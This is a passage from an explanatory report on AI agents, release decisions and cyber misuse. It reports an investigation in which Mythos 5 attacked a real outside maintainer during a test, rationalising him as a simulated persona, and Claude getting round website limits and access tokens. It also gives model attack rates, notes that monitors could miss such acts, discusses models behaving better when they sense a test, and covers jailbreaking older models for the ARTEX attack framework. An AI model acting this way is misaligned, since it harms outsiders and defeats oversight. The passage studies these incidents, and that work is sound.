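During the test, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas" who were part of the exercise. If that was a reasonable mistake, the incident looks more like an accident caused by a confusing test. To investigate this for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident without an internet connection, while another program supplied realistic responses to the model's actions (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

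A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task it writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of added information. They also asked the model directly whether an attack would hurt a real person and whether the rules of the exercise allowed it.

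With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet even with all 16 additions, it continued preparing or carrying out the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays. An explicit prohibition therefore usually stopped the attack, but facts that should have led the model to the same conclusion did not. Relying on prohibitions requires anticipating the harm, which AISI's own specialists had not done in this case.

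The model gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. In many answers it cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, as plenty of human programmers' projects do. In some it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was invented, although that was the real year. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too heavily, but they don't have the details of Anthropic's training needed to confirm this.

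To see whether other models behave similarly, they ran eight models through 100 invented hacking exercises, again in simulation. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
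| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The models all did the same exercises, none of which called for an attack on outsiders. If the user's intentions determined what an AI system does, the rates should have been about the same. The spread from 0 to 60 per cent must come mostly from differences between the models.

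The low figures are harder to interpret than the high one. Anthropic's newer models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test of their conduct, whereas Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models may therefore have behaved well because they recognised the test. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring because the model mostly held back due to practical obstacles, not because an attack would be wrong. In 89 per cent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently towards a real target.

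All these exercises involved breaking into computers, so the rates cannot be applied to an agent that does bookkeeping. The researchers also relied heavily on what the models wrote about their own reasoning, which they could not check independently.

### Unintended actions on real websites

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes cases that are milder and closer to everyday work. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also got round restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, evaded limits on its own web-fetching tool, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.

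Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It says the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the hacking incidents it had reported earlier in the year. It withheld some details to protect the organisations involved, which makes the cases harder for outsiders to judge. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

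Filling in forms and fetching data are typical jobs for an agent, and the report covers Anthropic's own use of Claude as well as Anthropic's tests of Claude. The strange conditions of a hacking exercise therefore can't easily explain everything.

Serious misconduct seems to be rare, though. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude attacked real systems after being wrongly told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million flagged transcripts from the same group and found no other incidents as severe. Tests may also exaggerate the problem. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did better in real use.

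### Who is responsible for what an agent does?

A defender of the tool view can point out that people chose everything that made the July incident possible. Anthropic trained the model. AISI set the goal, left the internet connection open, switched off the filters and had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. AISI accepts that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree", and that it was too slow to reconsider an old judgement about internet access as models improved.

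Calling an AI agent a tool is a good way to argue that people are responsible for what it does. The Record reports that the incidents raised questions about liability. Punishing a model would compensate nobody, and a company that blamed its agent would be evading responsibility, much as Floridi complained that designers do when they blame users. But people can be responsible for things that are not tools. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite, and an employer for an employee's mistake, even though dogs and employees act on their own.

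The argument is weaker as an account of causes. AISI chose conditions that allowed the attack, but not the attack itself. Under those conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol acted outside the exercise in 1 of 35 runs and Mythos 5 in 9 of 43. Some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind, so the nine runs are not fully independent. The conduct also doesn't resemble an ordinary defect such as faulty brakes, which fail in the same way whatever a pedestrian does. This agent changed its approach when people got in its way.

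Placing all the responsibility on users also becomes less fair as agents make more of the decisions. Somebody who asks Grok for an abusive image knows what will come out, but somebody who gives an agent an innocent goal may have no idea which steps it will take. The developer, who trained and tested the model, is better placed to know.

### Can people stay in control?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the tool view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and think that keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They accept that AI may transform society, as electricity did, but reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They expect people and organisations to keep control even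 of systems far more advanced than today's, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

Their reasons come from how people have handled earlier technologies. Industries where errors have serious consequences adopt new systems slowly. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because it was unsafe to let them learn by crashing. People also add controls after failures. Automated trading probably contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, and new curbs followed, including "circuit breakers" that halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor add that businesses also have a reason to be careful, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using.

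The July incident supports them in some respects. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in a secure environment. AISI's remedies were also fairly ordinary: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during the test, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. But AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A more capable agent might write code that a careful reviewer would accept.

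Monitoring may also be less dependable. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look justified. The business argument is also incomplete, because a company can profit from an agent whose mistakes occasionally harm outsiders. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive, for example, was not taking part in the test.

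Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people can keep control of AI, that would not make it *just* a tool in the reassuring sense. By their own account, keeping control takes a great deal of work, whereas a simple tool such as a hammer needs no supervision.

### What remains of "just a tool"

The claim that AI does nothing by itself is still true of systems that wait for a person at every step, but it is true of agents only in the sense that somebody has to start them. The claim that harm depends on the user is often true of deliberate misuse, but it isn't true in general, since AISI's staff only wanted an exercise solved. Calling AI morally neutral doesn't help the argument either, because a morally neutral agent could still attack a stranger.

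The defensible part of the claim that AI is just a tool is that people, not the software, should answer for what an AI system does. Those people include its developers and the organisations that decide what it can access, as well as its users, so punishing users and leaving the technology alone is not enough. This part of the claim is therefore a reason to examine how companies build and deploy their models.

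## Why would more people having access mean more harm?

When a company releases a model, it decides how many people can use it as well as what they can do with it. A simple product shows how the two decisions combine when some users mean to do harm:

expected successful attacks = people with access × share willing to do harm × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in a million would use a model for a serious attack, that each attacker tries once a year, and that 1 per cent of attempts succeed. Among 10,000 users, the expected number of attackers is 0.01, and the expected number of successful attacks is 0.0001 a year, or one every 10,000 years. Among 100 million users, the expected number of attackers is 100, and the expected number of successful attacks is one a year. Better defences might then cut the chance of success to 0.1 per cent.

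| People with access | Willing attackers | Successful attacks a year at a 1% chance | Successful attacks a year at a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| 100 million | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |

The better defences remove nine tenths of the attacks, but the wider release multiplies them by 10,000. To cancel that increase, defenders would have to cut each attack's chance of success from one in a hundred to one in a million.

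Because the factors multiply, neither access nor capability alone determines the risk. A model that guaranteed success would lead to 0.01 attacks a year among 10,000 users, compared with 1 a year for the much weaker model among 100 million. AI can also raise more than one factor at once. The technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how AI could make existing cyberattackers more efficient and also increase the number of potential attackers by lowering the skill they need.

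The product counts every successful attack, including those that would have happened without the model. Replacing the chance of success with the uplift, the amount by which the model raises that chance, gives the number of attacks the model adds. If the 100 attackers would have succeeded 0.4 per cent of the time without the model, the wide release adds 0.6 attacks a year rather than 1.

### Where the product is too simple

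The calculation assumes that the 10,000 users are a random sample of the public, but people who want to do harm have a reason to seek access. Suppose that a company limits its model to 10,000 customers and that 20 of the 100 willing attackers still get in, using false names or stolen accounts. The expected number of successful attacks is then 20 × 1% = 0.2 a year, which is 2,000 times the result of the simple calculation but only a fifth of the figure for a release to everybody. If the company's checks catch 18 of the 20, the figure falls to 0.02, although the number of customers hardly changes. The risk therefore depends heavily on who the users are, and an estimate based only on their number can be too high or too low.

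The share of people willing to attempt an attack can also grow. Morrow's model of falling costs implies that some people who would not have bothered with a harder attack will attempt an easier one.

Some attackers also gain more from a model than others. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publishing dangerous research makes the most difference to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply it but could not have worked it out themselves. Where that zone lies depends on what researchers publish. Working code helps people who could not have written it from a description, and trained weights help people who could not have paid for the training. A model that explains its own instructions and corrects a user's mistakes should extend the zone to people with very little skill.

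Attacks also differ greatly in the damage they do. A thousand frauds that each cost the victim £1,000 do £1 million of damage. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills a million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, even though the expected number of attacks is only 0.001. A fuller calculation would therefore multiply the product for each kind of attack by the damage such an attack does, then add up the results.

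Finally, the product leaves out people who mean no harm. Shevlane and Dafoe mention the Morris worm, which a graduate student released believing it would spread harmlessly. It was far more virulent than he expected. AISI's staff did not want Claude Mythos 5 to attack a stranger's software project either. For accidents like these, the number of users still matters, but it should be multiplied by the share of careless users or faulty runs, which may be much larger than one in a million.

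### When any one developer can release a model

Several developers often have similar models at the same time, and each decides separately whether to publish the weights. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why such decisions tend to err toward publishing, even if everyone cares only about the common good.

In their model, an action has some true value to the world, which nobody knows. Each party makes an estimate equal to the true value plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose that releasing a certain model would in fact do more harm than good, and that each developer has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial. Each one holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If the errors are independent, all *n* developers hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at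 least one of them releases the model is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 1% and five developers, the probability that somebody acts is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9 per cent. With 100 developers, it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. The probability rises even though no developer is more reckless, because the most optimistic developer determines the outcome and a larger group is more likely to contain somebody who is far too optimistic. When the individual risk of error is higher, the probability is high even in a small group. In one of the paper's examples, each party errs about 16 per cent of the time, and the probability that somebody acts reaches about half with only four parties.

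Once one developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can undo the release, and other developers' restraint makes no difference. The introduction of wild rabbits to Australia was similar. Many people could have done it before 1859, when a landowner called Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting. He reportedly thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

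The 63 per cent figure depends on AI developers' errors being independent, which they probably aren't. Developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they will often be right or wrong together. If they always made the same mistakes, 100 developers would be no more likely to release a harmful model than one. Commercial pressure, which the calculation leaves out, makes a harmful release more likely, because a company that stands to profit from a release may find it easier to believe it is safe.

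Bostrom and colleagues propose that each party should become more cautious as the number of others who could act increases. A developer would ask what it should believe if every other developer had considered the same decision and held back. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, also suggests that people can keep their own opinion and leave the decision to a group or an institution. Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the bias towards action, though the paper favours laws and established customs. A group of scientific journals adopted such a custom after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons. The journals agreed to screen papers for information that is especially easy to misuse.

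A common excuse for publishing is that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise every developer could use the same excuse to publish something that none of them would have published first.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without general consent mostly does good, and notes that people often bring up the curse to stop others from acting. The mathematics allows for this. If a release would be beneficial and each of five developers has only an even chance of recognising that, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 97 per cent. The freedom to act alone is therefore valuable where most of the contested actions are good and mistakes do little harm, but dangerous where a single mistake can do severe and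 permanent harm.

The same bias can also prevent a beneficial release. If all 100 developers had to agree, and each had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, they would block it 63 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the same curse in reverse, and give the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council as an example. Their argument therefore supports joint decisions, but not giving a veto to whoever is most worried about release.

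### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) presents the most extreme version of the worry about access. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. No civilisation has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy, and nobody can put a ball back after drawing it.

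Bostrom illustrates a black ball by changing one fact about nuclear physics. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anybody could have made a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

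In this story Szilard tries to keep the discovery secret, but he can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. Suppose the American government believes him and bans research in nuclear physics. Some students and professors guess the reason for the ban. One publishes the secret because he thinks the ban does more harm than good, an example of the unilateralist's curse, and scientists abroad discover it independently. Once a few cities have been destroyed, governments try to confiscate glass, batteries and magnets, and enforce the ban with police raids and executions. In a less optimistic version, societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

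A very small share of people could do great damage if enough people had access to a destructive technology. If a billion people could make a nuclear bomb, one in ten million wanted to, and 90 per cent of attempts succeeded, there would be 90 explosions (1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 90%). Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". The size of this group has hardly mattered for nuclear weapons, because only nine states have them.

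His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everybody opposes, and the world has no reliable way to solve problems that require countries to cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, so some people belong to the apocalyptic residual. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, a fall of more than half in the world's economic output lasting over a decade, or something equally bad.

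The story shows that such a technology is conceivable, but gives no evidence of how likely one is. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis is also about technology in general. An AI model might itself be a black ball, help somebody find one in biology, or help people protect themselves.

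Bostrom's general remedy would require both much stronger global government and surveillance that could catch anyone in the world in the act. Anyone who fears concentrated power would have reason to fear whoever ran that system. He also offers narrower measures for particular dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a machine for making it. A closed model is similar in that people can use it without having their own copy.

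### Access arms defenders too

Bostrom's bomb is useless for defence. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about real nuclear research, where a blueprint for a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, does not help anyone build a better bunker. But AI can help people defend themselves, so wider access might lower the chance that an attack succeeds even as it increases the number of attackers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) parodies the usual social media argument about this. One person warns that with AI it will take only "one crazy person" to destroy the world, and another replies that he can ask his own AI to make a vaccine.

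The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens to it when both sides become more capable at the same rate. One of their models concerns flaws in software. Attackers look for flaws to exploit, and defenders look for the same flaws in order to fix them. An attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If a system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, and if each side searches at random, the expected number of flaws the attacker can use is

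*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

The fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and a new AI tool makes the attacker and the defender equally good at finding them.

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender has missed | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 30 | 70% | 21 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 70 | 30% | 21 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

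At first, better tools help the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps the defender, who now misses few of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. Larger armies on both sides first help the attacker, who can concentrate troops at a gap in the defender's line, but eventually help the defender, who has enough troops to leave no gaps.

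So "AI helps defenders too" may be true without being reassuring for some years, if the tools are on the early part of the curve. The two sides may also have different tools. If attackers find 50 of 100 flaws and defenders find only 10, attackers can use 50 × 90/100 = 45 of them. If defenders find 90 instead, attackers can use only 5. This is an argument for giving defenders good models early. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that large American technology firms with early access to Claude Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it, and saw no sign that attackers exploited the extra ones. But the public did not have this access, so the result supports a head start for defenders and does not show what would happen if everybody had the model at once.

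Restricting access hurts the defenders it leaves out. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, points out that AI strengthens defences only for those who can obtain, afford and run the best systems. A country could lose access because of the price, a lack of data centres or another government's decision, while its enemies' attacks kept improving.

The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, but the defender still has to write a fix and users have to install it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that organisations in critical sectors find it hard to adopt AI security tools because there is no standard way to check their quality, a constraint attackers don't face. The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers add as they write code. Defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws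 faster than programmers create them. On the other hand, attackers and defenders who use similar tools will tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this favours the defender, since a flaw both sides have found is no use to the attacker.

### Why a virus may differ from a software flaw

Defenders eventually gain the advantage only if they can cover every point that somebody might attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe give missile defence as a case where this is probably impossible. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting its target. If the attacker fires 10 missiles, 2 get through on average. If both sides fire ten times as many, 20 get through. The ship could close every gap only by filling the air around it with interceptors, which would get in one another's way. More capability on both sides therefore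 helps the attacker at every stage here.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list attacks with pathogens (disease-causing microbes) among the cases for future work. These attacks seem to resemble the missiles more than the software, for several reasons. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, that the fix removes the flaw completely, and that computers can install it automatically over the Internet. By contrast, some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still had no vaccine when they wrote. Even a good vaccine has to be tested and manufactured, and then given to people one at a time.

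A piece of software has a limited number of flaws, but an attacker who can design new viruses isn't limited to a fixed list. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers used an AI model trained on biological data to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, although it infects bacteria, not people. Defenders would do better with measures that work against many pathogens, such as filtering the air in buildings, because they could install these before knowing which virus to expect. Installing them everywhere would take years, no matter how good anyone's AI model was.

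Shevlane and Dafoe expected most misuse of AI to exploit social habits, which are hard to change. In one fraud, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that habit. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore tentatively concluded that publishing AI research does less for security than publishing software flaws does. They wrote in 2020, before AI models became good at finding software flaws, and for that use the comparison with computer security is much closer. The balance between offence and defence varies across uses of AI, so a release that helps defenders in one field can help attackers in another.

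Tabarrok is more optimistic because he thinks new technologies have rarely shifted the balance. Part of his evidence is a graph of deaths in conflict over the centuries, which shows no clear trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* accepts that this suggests some kind of stability, but objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. That objection seems right. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that, according to some scholars, leaders may avoid war when attacking is easy because the outcome is so uncertain. Deaths could then stay low even if attackers had a large advantage. Fear of a worse war would also do little to restrain someone in the apocalyptic residual.

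### Motive, skill and materials

Some critics think the argument exaggerates the importance of knowledge. Few people want to commit mass murder, and those who do may lack the skill, equipment or materials. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts still see serious barriers for novices, who would have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out complex procedures.

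A model can make a successful attack more likely even if other barriers keep the chance small. Suppose that an attacker has to understand a method, obtain the materials and do the laboratory work, and has a 10 per cent chance of managing each. The chance of managing all three is 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1%. A model that explains the method perfectly raises this to 1 per cent. The other two barriers still stop 99 per cent of attackers, but ten times as many succeed as before. If nobody can get the materials, the chance is zero whatever the model explains, which is a good reason to guard materials as well as models.

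A model may also help with skill. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people normally acquire by doing the work, and Bengio and colleagues say that AI systems can provide some of it. They cite a study in which o3, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Advice from a model is still not the same as hands-on experience, and trials are needed to measure how much it helps a novice in the laboratory.

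The main protection may have been that the same person so rarely has both the motive and the skill to do harm. The record of failed biological attacks suggests that people willing to do harm are much less competent than everyone else. If so, multiplying the share of willing people by an average chance of success overstates the danger from technologies that require expertise. But a model that supplies the expertise removes some of that protection, because it gives the most help to people who have the motive but lack the skill.

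Another reason for calm, according to Astral Codex Ten, is that warnings would come first. Before AI makes biological attacks a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective, and an attack by post that would have killed one person might kill two. Governments would then panic and ban the models long before anybody could wipe out a town. The best objection, which the essay itself raises, is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that nobody may attempt one between the small increase and the enormous one. The essay argues that this is less likely, because AI should make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and because AI-assisted hacking should alarm governments anyway. A ban after the first attack could stop the release of stronger models, but it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

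## What harm has wider access to AI done so far?

Capable AI models have been widely available since 2022, long enough for some of the predicted harms to appear. The best evidence concerns cyberattacks, sexual images made without the subject's consent, and biological weapons. In each case, it matters how much AI helped and whether the people responsible used open or closed models.

### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

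On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using what the agency calls "agentic offensive frameworks". These are programs that connect a language model to hacking tools and let it work as an agent, using the tools step by step. The frameworks began as software for red teaming, which means attacking an organisation's systems with its permission to find weak points.

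ARTEX, the framework that attracted the most attention, came out in July as an open-source tool for testing security. Attackers were misusing it within weeks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026). The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. On 5 December it extended the warning to similar tools in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which dates AI-enabled campaigns against governments, police forces and other critical organisations to at least October. The FBI writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order requires it to (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026).

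The FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents, and "a marked rise" doesn't specify how large the rise was. Japan has better figures because companies there must report leaks of personal data to a regulator within a few days of discovering them. The table combines numbers from *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). Japan's fiscal year begins in April.

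| Period | Reports of unauthorised access | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025, whole year | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate of reports in early October was about five times September's and 15 times the average for the previous fiscal year. But one break-in can produce many reports, because many companies keep customer data with the same cloud provider. On 13 November, for example, an attack on one service run by the firm Plaid exposed data from about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). The regulator's figures also leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the number of affected companies could be higher.

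The research firm MM Research Institute counted 237 breaches in Japan in November. That is far below the regulator's figure for half of October, but the two organisations evidently count differently, so the gap doesn't show that the surge had passed. Of these breaches, 52 were at cloud services for businesses, which had had fewer than 10 a month until the summer.

Security companies outside Japan saw a rise as well. Reuters asked 16 security, technology and insurance firms about October, and Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) carries the results. Some of the answers were:

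| Firm | Change in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Attacks tripled from a year earlier |
| Cisco | Incidents more than double the 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents up 72% from a year earlier |
| LevelBlue | Incidents up 60% from a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Incidents up 41% from a year earlier, severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents up 27% from a year earlier |
| Sophos and Huntress | Incidents flat from a year earlier |

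These firms sell help against hackers, so they have some incentive to raise alarm. Still, Sygnia says it turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year, and a company gains little by refusing customers. One American firm that agreed to pay a ransom had to wait because the criminals were too busy to take the payment. The flat figures from Sophos and Huntress suggest that the surge was uneven. The growth Rapid7 saw was in lower-level intrusions.

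### How much of the surge was due to AI?

The evidence that attackers used AI is stronger than the evidence about how many attacks depended on it. Investigators can often recognise an AI agent by signs the FBI lists, including very fast decisions and rapid changes to failed requests. In Japan, though, people only think that AI was behind many of the breaches, and the regulator's reports do not measure this. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, notes that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions. His statement confirms that AI was involved but not that the attack would have failed without it.

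Some alarming events of the same weeks don't belong in the count. In mid-November Microsoft's office software failed, American flights stopped for hours and several large banks had problems. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that officials had linked none of these outages to ARTEX. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they appeared to come partly from organisations rushing to install fixes for flaws that AI had found.

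On 3 November, NCSC officials were pointing to a large number of newly discovered software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the agency announced a rise in attacks that had begun in September. The two statements can both be right, because software makers were finding and fixing the new flaws, hundreds at a time, while attackers that autumn were mostly using weaknesses that were already widely known.

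The NCSC's main finding was that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". It added that a typical attacker could already get the hacking tools the agents used. Ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. An earlier NCSC assessment had predicted that AI would increase attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes.

AI added speed, persistence and low cost. The agents search more thoroughly than people do and adjust at once when something fails. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten password or key that might have lain unnoticed for years, which an agent can now find in minutes. The FBI's November alert, quoted in ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026), likewise described the benefit of ARTEX as a large saving of time. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike,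 described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the hacker gave the agent little more than a target. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

A familiar attack can do more damage when it takes less work to carry out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one organisation in a hundred has left a well-known flaw unfixed. A hacker who needs a day to check each organisation will check about 200 in a working year and find two victims. If an AI agent can check 200 in an afternoon, the same hacker can find two victims every afternoon, and so far more in a year, without a new method or any more skill.

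The same finding is good news for defenders, who can stop most of these attacks with existing methods. The frameworks are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that later ones may be built for stealth. David Chismon of the NCSC, who co-wrote its November post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. That would fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which better tools for finding flaws help the attacker first.

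### Open models, resold access and the frameworks

According to the NCSC, attackers got their AI from "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets other programs send requests to a model on its owner's servers. The resellers sell this access without the owner's permission, so their customers can use a closed model without the owner knowing who they are.

Loui said that a good framework can turn an easily available model such as DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, into a strong hacking tool. "These are older models, the safeguards are easy to overcome," he said, and if the model refuses a request, the user can start a new session and try again. CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that are handing more and more decisions to AI agents.

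The NCSC mentions open models and resold access together and gives no figure for either, so its warning doesn't show how much of the surge depended on open models. Resold access would probably have supported some of the attacks even without open models. Developers can at least ban resellers' accounts when they find them.

The timing suggests that the frameworks mattered at least as much as the models. If many of the attackers were using older models, the models alone don't explain why the rise began in September 2026. ARTEX, by contrast, came out in July, and the FBI dates its misuse to August. The software site GitHub removed ARTEX on 8 October, but most of the known copies appeared later. In data collected between June and late November, researchers counted 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible from the internet, of which 7,596 (90 per cent) first appeared after the removal. Some belonged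 to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count measures how far the program spread rather than how many people attacked anyone with it.

ThreatRoundup reports that people still choose the targets of these attacks and supervise the tools. Most of the attacks were therefore deliberate misuse, unlike the July incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders nobody had told it to attack. Calling AI a tool describes these cases fairly well, but the tool still made a large difference to how much harm its users could do.

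### What Anthropic learned from the accounts it banned

Companies that run closed models have records of how people misuse them. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. For each account, staff summarized what the user had done and matched it against a standard catalogue of hacking techniques.

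According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), about 67 per cent of the accounts (560) had used Claude to write malicious software. About 6.5 per cent (54) had used it for the harder task of moving from one computer to others inside a network they had already entered. Use of Claude to write deceptive emails fell. Anthropic also found evidence consistent with AI making low-skilled attackers more capable, some of whom were now working at the technical level of much more skilled ones.

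If that is right, a lack of skill now stops fewer would-be attackers, and companies can't judge how dangerous a hacker is by how sophisticated their methods are. Anthropic concludes that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, meaning how well they organise AI and other tools into one operation, rather than in technical skill.

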